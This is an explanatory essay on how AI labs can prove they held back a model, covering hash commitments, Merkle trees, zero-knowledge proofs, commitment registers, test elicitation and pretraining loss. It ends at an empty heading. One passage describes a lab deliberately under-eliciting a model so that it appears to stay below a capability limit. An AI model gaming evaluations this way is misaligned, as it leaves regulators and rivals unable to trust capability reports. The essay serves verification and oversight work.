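# Can an AI lab credibly prove that it held back a capability?

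## What a lab has to show

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Outsiders cannot tell from the essay whether a training run was ready to start in November, what Anthropic used the chips for instead, or whether it would have waited anyway.

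Announcements like this are restraint claims, in which a lab says that it had a capability, could have released or used it, and chose not to. They go back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI unveiled the language model GPT-2 and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that some researchers thought this a wise precaution and others a publicity stunt. Much more now depends on such claims, because they may influence whether rival labs slow down and whether governments step in. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

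The prover is the lab that makes the claim. The verifier, who has to judge it, may be a rival, a regulator, an auditor or a member of the public. What the prover has to show depends first on what it says it held back.

### Four things a lab can hold back

A lab can withhold a finished model from the public and still use it. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" and said it had no plans to release it externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also said that its own staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding, for agentic work (tasks that a model carries out on its own over many steps) and for generating data. This is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the lab that made it, whether or not the model is ever released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a lab may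 use a model this way for the model's whole life. A verifier therefore can't assume that an unreleased model is unused. It is also hard to know from outside what models a lab has. Unnamed sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, about the far stronger models that both labs reportedly held in November 2026.

A lab can also delay a launch. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. The public can examine a delayed model once it is released, but can still doubt when it was ready and when the lab had planned to launch it.

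A lab withholds a feature when it sells a model but blocks part of what the model can do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some flagged requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company had made the switch visible to users after complaints about silent downgrades. This kind of restraint claim is the easiest to check, since any customer can send a request and see the response.

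A withheld training run leaves nothing to examine, because the model does not exist yet. Anthropic's November claim concerns a delay of this kind. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described a delay to training, which matches the essay's wording. The two are easy to confuse because Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had recently paused some general releases and had limited staff use of another model. A verifier would look for different evidence of a training delay than of a release delay. The labs' written policies also distinguish the two. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to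 halt deployment separately from commitments to halt development.

### Lab A

A hypothetical lab, Lab A, owns 100,000 AI chips. It finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 15 April, but releases it on 15 October. It says it held the model back for six months (183 days) because it was worried about safety.

That one sentence contains five separate assertions:

1. The capability existed at a stated date. Lab A had the model on 1 March.
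2. It was as strong as stated. The model of 1 March could already do what Lab A says it could do.
3. The lab did not release it, use it or develop it further during the delay.
4. The lab would otherwise have done so. Without the decision to hold back, the model would have gone out on 15 April.
5. The reason was the one the lab gave. Lab A waited because of safety, and not because of cost, a fault or a lack of customers.

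A lab can be truthful about some of these claims and wrong or dishonest about the rest. For instance, Anthropic claims only that it did not release Model 2, and it reported heavy internal use of the model.

The first two parts are different when a lab has withheld a training run rather than a finished model. The lab has to show that it had the chips, data and code ready to train the model, and it can only forecast how strong the model would have been. Such forecasts have some basis. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training, to forecast how strong a model will be once pretraining ends.

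### Positive facts, negatives and counterfactuals

One good piece of evidence can be enough to show that a capability exists and how strong it is. When Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it published examples of what the model had found, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. OpenBSD's maintainers can confirm that the bug is real, which makes it better evidence than a score on a test that Anthropic ran itself. It is harder to prove when a model gained a capability. Lab A could have improved its model between March and October, so the abilities that customers see in October do not establish what the model could do in the spring.

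The third part is a negative, so to prove it the lab has to rule out every way it could be false. Lab A's chips supply 2.4 million chip-hours a day, or about 439 million over the 183 days. If it accounts for 99 per cent of them, about 4.4 million chip-hours remain in which it could have run the model or trained it further, and it could also have rented chips elsewhere. Even an honest lab uses the model during a safety delay, because it has to run the model to test it and probably changes the model to fix problems the tests find. So Lab A cannot truthfully say that it did not use the model at all, and has to say which uses it allowed and show that there were no others.

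Anthropic has promised that, for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers 14 days absurdly short. Proving that Anthropic kept the promise would require reviewing everything the model did in those two weeks and deciding which tasks counted as capabilities research. The line between that research and ordinary engineering is unlikely to be clear.

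Much depends on what "develop it further" covers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the November delay on the assumption that Anthropic's other research continued as before. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that a six-week delay to pretraining sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The model relies on many uncertain assumptions, but the estimate shows how a lab could tell the strict truth about a training run while barely slowing down.

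The fourth part is the counterfactual, or what would have happened otherwise. No direct record of it can exist, because the April release never took place. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training, in which case pretraining would have paused anyway. The announcement doesn't rule this out.

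Restraint may also explain only part of a delay. Suppose that Lab A's engineers had discovered in early April that the model cost too much to run, and that fixing this would have pushed the launch to 15 July regardless of safety concerns. Of the 183 days between the planned date and the actual release, only the last 92 would then be due to restraint.

A lab's stated reason is partly a matter of record, because a verifier can look for what people wrote and said when they made the decision. But "we waited because of safety" also means "without the safety worry we would not have waited", which is a second counterfactual. Labs often have several motives at once. Anthropic cited both national security and its terms of service for the downgraded requests to Fable 5. Those terms forbid customers to use the model to build competing AI systems. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views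 on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected labs to keep their base models internal for two reasons unrelated to safety: the models are uneconomical to serve, and outsiders could copy their abilities by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. If cost alone would have kept Lab A's model off the market until October, the safety worry may have been sincere but made no difference.

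### What each verifier needs

A rival mostly needs the third part. If it slows down because Lab A says it has slowed down, and Lab A is in fact using the held-back model to build the next one, the rival loses ground it may not recover. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The fear is reasonable. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views*, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. A rival also needs the evidence during the delay, because proof that arrives a year later can't guide its decision. Lab A's motives matter less to it, except as a clue to how long the delay will last. Proposals for joint pauses reflect these needs. An account published by Fudan University describes one in which leading labs in several countries would stop together, subject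 to effective verification, on the grounds that a lab that paused alone would fall behind without making anyone safer.

Governments need to know how strong the model is and what the lab does with it, in enough detail to justify an order. Amodei wants governments to have the power to block both releases and internal training, under a defined administrative process, and an agency that used this power would have to give grounds. Testing the final version just before launch will not supply those grounds. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks may arise during internal deployment, long before a release. Governments have an advantage over the other verifiers because they can receive secrets, which Lab A would be least willing to give a rival. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal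 Deployments?* (2026) recommends that where publishing figures on how a lab divides its computing power might intensify the race, the lab should give them to regulators in non-public reports or to third parties under non-disclosure agreements.

The public includes customers, investors, voters and people deciding where to work, and it mainly gives labs credit. That credit depends on parts four and five, because nobody admires a lab for holding back a product that was not ready or for presenting a budget problem as a matter of conscience. Those two parts have the least direct evidence, and most members of the public cannot assess the technical evidence for the other three either. They rely on what the lab publishes or on someone they trust to examine the evidence for them. In September, Amodei conceded the weakness of relying on what a lab publishes: "we are still the ones choosing what to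 include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a remedy, the embedded evaluator, who is an outside reviewer with continuing, employee-like access to a lab's people, systems and records.

### Why a lab might exaggerate, and why it might understate

A lab that says it is withholding a very strong model gains if people believe the model is that strong, and outsiders cannot test it to catch an exaggeration. Simon Willison, a software developer and commentator, called talk of a model too dangerous to release "a great way to build buzz around a new model", though he expected that the caution was warranted for Mythos Preview. There are other rewards. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. *Anthropic hits pause on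 the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent at the opening when it announced its training delay, less than two weeks after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors were rewarding, particularly as the essay announcing the delay also covered staff moves and proposals for legislation. But the rise makes it harder to argue that the delay must be sincere because it was expensive.

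The incentive reverses when a lab claims to have stayed under a limit. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Under such a rule, a lab close to a limit has an incentive to make its model look weak. It could put little effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. METR's list of common policy elements accordingly includes an intention to test in ways that do not underestimate a model. The lab could also stay within a limit on pretraining loss and then add ability through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and reward that the loss figure leaves out.

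A lab can prove that a model is at least this strong by demonstrating it, but to prove that the model is no stronger, the lab has to prove a negative. Suppose Lab A's model solves 60 of 100 hard problems while a verifier watches. The verifier then knows that the model can solve 60, but not whether better instructions or another week of work would have raised the score to 80. OpenAI had the same problem with its own model in August 2026, when it slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

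Lab A may have reason to tell investors that a model is powerful and tell a regulator that the same model is under the threshold. A verifier who sees only one of these statements should at least ask whether the lab would have wanted to overstate or understate the model's capabilities.

The table sets the five parts beside the evidence that bears on them.

| Part of the claim | Kind of fact | What Lab A has to show | Evidence that bears on it |
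|---|---|---|---|
| The capability existed | Positive | It had the model on 1 March | Hash commitments (short published codes that fix a secret file's contents); training logs; outside witnesses |
| It was as strong as stated | Positive, or negative if the claim is to have stayed under a limit | The March model had the abilities that Lab A reports | Dated test results; tests by outsiders; finds that others can check, such as software flaws; records of elicitation effort |
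| No release, use or further development | Negative | Between 1 March and 15 October it put the model to no use beyond those it declares | Attestation (signed statements from hardware about what it ran); compute accounting (matching declared work against all the work the chips could have done); access logs; embedded evaluators |
| It would otherwise have happened | Counterfactual | Without the decision, the release would have gone ahead on 15 April | Launch plans and customer contracts from before the decision; chips reserved for serving the model; the lab's usual gap between finishing and releasing |
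| The reason was the one given | Part record, part counterfactual | Concern about safety made the difference | Minutes and messages from the time; staff testimony; conditions for release set in advance; what the lab did with the extra months |

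## Showing that the capability existed

To prove in October that it had the model on 1 March, Lab A has to prepare the evidence on 1 March without revealing the model.

### Fixing a file and a date

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a string that looks unrelated. Computing the string is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string.

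To make a hash commitment, Lab A takes a file m, picks a long random number r and computes

c = H(m, r)

where H is the hash function. It publishes c and keeps m and r to itself. Months later it opens the commitment by publishing m and r, and anyone can run H on the two and see whether c comes out.

The random number r protects files whose contents a rival could guess. Suppose the file is one line giving a launch date. Without r, the rival could hash "launch on 1 April", then "launch on 2 April" and so on, and would find the match within a few hundred tries. If r is 256 bits long, the rival also has to guess one number out of 2^256, which is infeasible.

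The commitment also binds Lab A. To cheat, the lab would need a second file that gives the same c, called a collision, so that it could choose in October which file to show. For a good n-bit hash function, finding a collision takes about 2^(n/2) tries, or 2^128 for a 256-bit hash. A computer making a billion billion tries a second would need roughly ten trillion years. Anthropic and OpenAI reported unnamed weaknesses in widely used cryptography in December 2026, so a careful lab might publish hashes from two unrelated functions. To cheat, it would then have to break both.

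A hash doesn't show when it was made, so Lab A has to put c somewhere the lab cannot later alter or backdate it, such as a newspaper notice, a public blockchain, a regulator's files or a timestamping service that signs c together with the time. The timestamp shows that the file existed no later than 1 March, though the file may be older.

Anthropic could have used a timestamp in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, one of its mathematicians, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alpöge dated the discovery to late on a Sunday night but announced it on the Friday, a day after the company's stock market debut. The public has only his word for the Sunday date. A hash posted that night would have established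 the date without revealing anything to investors or rival mathematicians.

Undated work had already caused a public quarrel in September, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations, though it said, in an account Willison quotes, that its effort began after a rumour it later connected with the two men. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had posted a hash of their notes in August, they could show how far they had got by then, but not what OpenAI had heard.

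### Anthropic's fifteen hashes

Anthropic published hash commitments in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. More than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found had no patch yet, and describing them would have helped attackers, so *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 hashes of reports and working exploits instead. These documents concern web browsers, a phone's lock screen, cryptography libraries and the Linux kernel, among other targets. The team promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of telling the software's makers about the flaw.

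The method was sound, with minor flaws. Anthropic explains that nobody can read the files from the hashes because of "pre-image resistance", the difficulty of working back from a hash to a file, and adds that it cannot swap the files "for similar reasons". But a lab that prepared two files in advance would only need to find a collision, meaning two files with the same hash, which is easier. For the 224-bit hashes that Anthropic used, this would take about 2^112 tries, still far beyond any computer. Anthropic also doesn't mention adding a random number to the files before hashing them. That does little harm with long exploit code that nobody could guess, but if a lab used the same method for a one-line launch date, others could find the date by hashing guesses.

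In July the post still listed all 15 hashes. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke its promise, because the 135 days start when it reports a flaw. Even if it had reported a flaw on the day of the post, the deadline would have been 20 August. But an outsider who doesn't know when Anthropic reported each flaw can't tell when each promise falls due, so Lab A should give every commitment a calendar date.

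A footnote to the post says that the files "could be empty". Once Anthropic releases one, a programmer can run the exploit to see whether it works. The hash shows that Anthropic had the exploit by 7 April, but not whether Mythos Preview or a member of staff wrote it.

### Opening one file out of many

Lab A will want to show different files to different people. It can do this with a Merkle tree, which combines many commitments into one. Say that on 1 March it has four files: the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), transcripts of its tests, the release plan and the training log. It hashes each with its own random number, then hashes the results in pairs until one string remains:

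- h1 = H(weights, r1), h2 = H(transcripts, r2), h3 = H(release plan, r3), h4 = H(training log, r4)
- h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4)
- root = H(h12, h34)

In March, Lab A publishes only the root, with a timestamp. In October, it opens the release plan by publishing the plan, r3, h4 and h12. A verifier computes h3 from the plan and r3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the result with the March root. The verifier learns nothing about the other three files. To open one file out of a million, the lab needs to reveal only about 20 extra hashes.

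In October Lab A can open the transcripts to the public in the same way. On their own they prove little, because someone could have typed them on 28 February without any model, so an inspector has to check them against the weights. Lab A won't publish the weights, since anyone who had them could run the model, but it can let the inspector into its data centre. The inspector hashes the weights, confirms that they belong to the March root, runs the model on the questions from the transcripts and compares the answers. The answers need not match word for word, because models often answer with some randomness, but the March weights should solve about as many problems as the transcripts report. The hash check addresses the worry that Lab A quietly improved its model between March and October, because improved weights would give a different hash.

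If Lab A forgot to commit in March, nothing it does later can replace that commitment. Its logs and backups may be accurate, but it could have edited them at any time before the inspector arrived.

### Results that are hard to find and easy to check

A lab can sometimes show a capability without revealing anything about the model, by publishing something that only a very capable system could have produced and that outsiders can check. Software flaws such as the OpenBSD bug qualify, since a project's maintainers can confirm them. The Decoder reports Anthropic's statement that an automated testing tool had run one faulty line in the video library FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw that Mythos Preview found there. Carlini and colleagues add that a previously unknown flaw cannot have been in the model's training data, so the model cannot have simply reproduced it from that data.

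Mathematics offers even cleaner cases because people can write proofs in Lean, a programming language, in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Alpöge released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. There was no accompanying paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The next day, volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the code proves the hypothesis. They had to establish that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean's core (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). They used several independent proof-checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*) and didn't have to trust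 Anthropic or understand the argument.

So by 20 November someone working with Claude could do what nobody had managed in more than 150 years. This is close to the strongest possible evidence that a capability exists. But a restraint claim is about a particular model, and the Lean code doesn't show who or what wrote it.

It leaves open, among other things, how much of the work the humans did. Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Alpöge himself wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that it had not outpaced him throughout. The difference matters when judging whether a lab was right to hold a model back, because a model that can do great things alongside a leading number theorist may be much less dangerous, and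 much less useful to a rival, than one that can do them for any customer who asks.

The result also doesn't show which model produced it, and Associated Press names the model only as Claude. Anthropic has been more specific about other results. In August it credited an unreleased Claude with a smaller result connected with the Riemann hypothesis, and in its account of the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem it named an internal research model "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1". Those statements are helpful, but they are the lab's own claims, and Lean can't confirm them because it checks only the mathematics.

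OpenAI said more about how its model worked when it published results from an internal version of Astra on 1 August. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least ten years, including the densest packing of spheres in many dimensions and the existence of "non-sofic" groups, a central open question in group theory. OpenAI says its system produced the mathematical arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. OpenAI also released the model's narration of its thinking for each solution. These narrations are some evidence of which work the model did and which people did, though a lab could edit them.

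OpenAI described the ten as "a selection" and said the tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), who took this as the cost of each problem, pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent the same amount on without finding a solution. A model that solves ten problems out of ten is very different from one that solves ten out of a thousand, but the published proofs would look identical.

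The cost of a success includes the failed attempts. Carlini and colleagues say that the run in which Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but that this figure is misleading because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The thousand runs together cost just under $20,000. OpenAI reported that its agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, which they solved, and about 300 billion on all the problems they attempted, which Willison prices at $15 million at the public rates for GPT-6 Astra.

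A lab can remove the doubt that it reported only its successes by letting someone else choose the problems. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set ten research problems under the name First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. Because the number of problems was public, OpenAI could not leave the failures out of the count.

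The date of a published result can also be useful evidence. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) dates the slowdown over Astra's possible hacking abilities to 7 August, six days after the ten results came out. Outsiders therefore had good reason to believe that a very strong unreleased model existed before OpenAI announced any restraint, but they could not check whether the version that did the mathematics was the one with the hacking abilities.

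### Tying a result to a model with zero-knowledge proofs

The inspector in Lab A's data centre could link a result to the March weights, but a rival will not accept an inspector whom Lab A chose, and Lab A will not let a rival near the weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by showing a verifier that a computation on secret data gave a stated result, without revealing anything else about the data. Lab A would use one to prove that the weights it committed to on 1 March produce a particular answer to a particular question.

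Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if Lab A commits to a line and the verifier checks it at one of a billion points chosen at random, a false line will pass at most one time in a billion. Zero-knowledge systems do this with polynomials, which can encode a very long computation in a single curve. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier picks at random among p points, a false polynomial passes with probability at most d/p. Designers make p large enough that this chance is negligible.

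For a neural network, the steps are these:

1. Lab A commits to its weights. Ordinary hashes are slow to handle inside these proofs, so on 1 March it should also publish a second commitment of a kind designed for them.
2. It runs the model on a public question and records every addition and multiplication along the way.
3. It encodes this record as polynomials and commits to them, which stops it from adjusting them later.
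4. The verifier picks random points, and Lab A returns the values there, masked with random numbers so that they give away nothing about the weights.
5. The verifier checks that the values fit together, and that they fit the question, the answer and the commitment from March.

In practice, Lab A can derive the random points from a hash of its own commitments, so it can publish one proof that anyone can check.

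The obstacle is the amount of computing this takes. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang described a system called zkLLM that generated a proof of one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. A modern chip does the same pass without a proof in about a second or less, so proving it multiplied the computing time by roughly a thousand.

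Labs don't publish the size of their best models, but suppose that Lab A's has a trillion weights, that proving time grows in proportion to size, and that one pass covers about 2,000 tokens. Each pass would then take about 19 chip-hours to prove. A test with 100 short answers would need about 1,900 chip-hours, which Lab A's 100,000 chips could supply in just over a minute. By this estimate, the lab has enough computing power to produce proofs about short answers from a frontier model, but engineers would still have to make the method work for a model too large to fit on one chip.

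Proofs are less practical for long work. The 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote to solve Navier–Stokes come to 65 million passes, and proving them all would occupy every chip that Lab A owns for about 17 months. Lab A could instead commit to the whole transcript and prove only 1,000 passes that the verifier picks at random, which would take the same chips less than 12 minutes. If staff had faked 1 per cent of the transcript, the verifier would almost certainly notice. But a sceptic would worry that a mathematician had slipped in one decisive idea and passed it off as the model's, and the verifier would have only about one chance in 65,000 of picking the pass that contained it.

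For now, giving verifiers direct access is probably easier than building a zero-knowledge proof. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research, and that physical inspection of data centres could often replace them. They also describe rerunning part of a lab's declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, though they call finding such a place "a tall order". A regulator who is allowed to see the weights hardly needs a zero-knowledge proof, but a rival does because no lab will show it the weights.

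### Committing to many files and opening one

Lab A can still choose which commitments to reveal. Suppose that on 1 March it commits to twelve release plans, one for each of the next twelve months. In October it opens the plan that says 15 April and doesn't mention the other eleven. The hash matches and the timestamp is genuine, but the plan is worthless as evidence because Lab A could have opened whichever one suited it. A Merkle tree makes this easier, because the root is the same length whether it covers four files or four million, so it doesn't reveal how many plans Lab A committed to.

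The same trick works with tests. Say a weak model has a 5 per cent chance of passing some test by luck. If Lab A runs the test 20 times and commits to each transcript separately, it has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one pass that it can open.

The remedy is a public register of commitments, which someone other than the lab should run. Each entry gets the next number in the series, the date it was received, a label such as "release plan" or "test run", and a date by which the lab must open it. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, so that nobody can remove an entry without breaking the chain. If a lab submits a Merkle root, it must also state the number and kinds of files the root covers. When the opening date arrives, the lab opens the commitment, shows it privately to an inspector if the contents are dangerous, or explains in public why it will do neither. Verifiers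 give no credit for a commitment that is not in the register, and they count an unexplained silence against the lab. Under these rules, everyone could see that Lab A had registered twelve release plans, so opening one of them would not impress anyone.

The lab must also register a test before it knows the result, or it will register only the tests that the model passed. Leading medical journals similarly refuse to publish a drug trial unless its sponsors registered it before enrolling the first patient.

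Anthropic already runs something close to this for software flaws. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, announced it to a public security mailing list on 23 May, when 1,596 flaws had been disclosed to the makers of 281 open-source projects. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 hash commitments in its public ledger. The most important rule in *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) is that hashes are never removed from the ledger. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the entry stays and is marked. When it reveals the details of a finding, it publishes the exact file it hashed, so anyone can recompute the hash.

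The ledger falls short of the full remedy in several ways. Anthropic runs it alone. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash, so a sceptic should rely on the first date an outsider saved a copy. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before opening it, the public sees the hash and the date but no reason. The ledger also covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so Anthropic chooses which findings to commit to. Its models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, but there are good reasons not to list them all, since many may be duplicates or false alarms.

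Even so, the ledger made it easier for critics to check Anthropic's disclosures. Three weeks after the launch, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, pointed out that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit unopened, that Anthropic had added nothing since the first day, and that the ledger omitted the one catalogued flaw that Anthropic had named when it announced Mythos Preview. By November that flaw was on the dashboard, which had reached its fortieth revision. Garrity could make these complaints only because Anthropic had published a list and a deadline; the 15 hashes in the April post would have given him much less to check.

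A lab could follow all of these rules and still mislead people about its plans. Suppose Lab A registers a single release plan on 1 March, with a launch date of 15 April, and opens it on time in October. The register proves that the plan existed in March. But if Lab A's managers already knew that the model cost too much to sell before the autumn, they could have written the same plan just to open it later, and its hash would still match.

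## Measuring how strong the held-back model was

If Lab A registered its March test results and opens them in October, a verifier knows that the transcripts are genuine. But how much they show about the model's strength depends on the tests and on how hard the lab tried to get good results.

### Why a test gives only a floor

A test result can establish a model's minimum ability but not its maximum, because when a model fails, the testers may have withheld a tool it needed or stopped it too early.

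A model's true ability can be far above the floor set by its test scores. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes hacking tests that Meta ran poorly. Other researchers used better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5 per cent to 100 per cent. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests weren't good evidence of that. Anthropic scored Claude 3.6 Sonnet at 0.21 on a group of AI research tasks and version 3.7 at 0.24, although METR had already measured 0.51 for version 3.6. Anthropic warned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable, but the gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. Stein-Perlman chose these cases to support an argument, so they don't show how often labs' scores are this far below what their models can do.

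The number of attempts matters too. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row 35 per cent of the time, so ten straight failures are weak evidence that a model can't do something. Results can also depend on how long a model is allowed to think. In the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown criticised the usual tables of test scores for ignoring this.

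A lab that claims its model was very strong only has to prove a minimum level of ability. A lab that claims its model stayed under a limit can't prove a maximum, but it can make a hidden ability less likely by publishing how many attempts, which tools and how much computing it gave the model, and by showing that the score stopped rising as it added more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used similar reasoning in its review of hacking tests, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had cut GPT-4o off at 10 million tokens in a simulated network attack, while newer models got 100 million. Epoch AI used the result anyway because GPT-4o had stopped improving long before the cut-off. If Lab A's model is still improving when its budget runs out, the verifier learns only that the model can do at least that well.

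Scoring well below the limit also helps. A score of 30 against a limit of 70 leaves more room for error from poor elicitation than a score of 65 does, though Meta's case suggests that even 30 may not be low enough.

### What loss measures

Pretraining loss avoids most of the elicitation problem, because testers don't ask the model to do anything. They give it a text and record how well it predicts each token from the ones before. If the model gave the correct tokens the probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN, the loss is

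L = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how perplexity is calculated. The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", then does the same for every other token. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is L, and perplexity is e^L. The model must not have seen the text in training, or the tester would be measuring memorization.

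Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki accepted that publishing them would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At a loss of 0.99, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 37 per cent, compared with 47 per cent at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

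He argues for basing common limits on loss because one number covers a broad range of abilities, does not hit a maximum as ordinary tests do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Loss may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet, but it doesn't show which abilities those will be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

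OpenAI's curve bends sharply. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend may come from the way OpenAI measured loss. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text.

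Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by posting Anthropic's own curve, which includes three models the public has never used. The table gives the figures from his post as listed in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

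| Model | Loss on its own lab's test text | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic, unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
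| Anthropic, unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic, unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

According to Kaplan, the November model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally. This is an unusually specific statement about a held-back model. A verifier could check its figures if the model is ever released, but for now outsiders have to take them on trust.

### Why the two curves can't be compared

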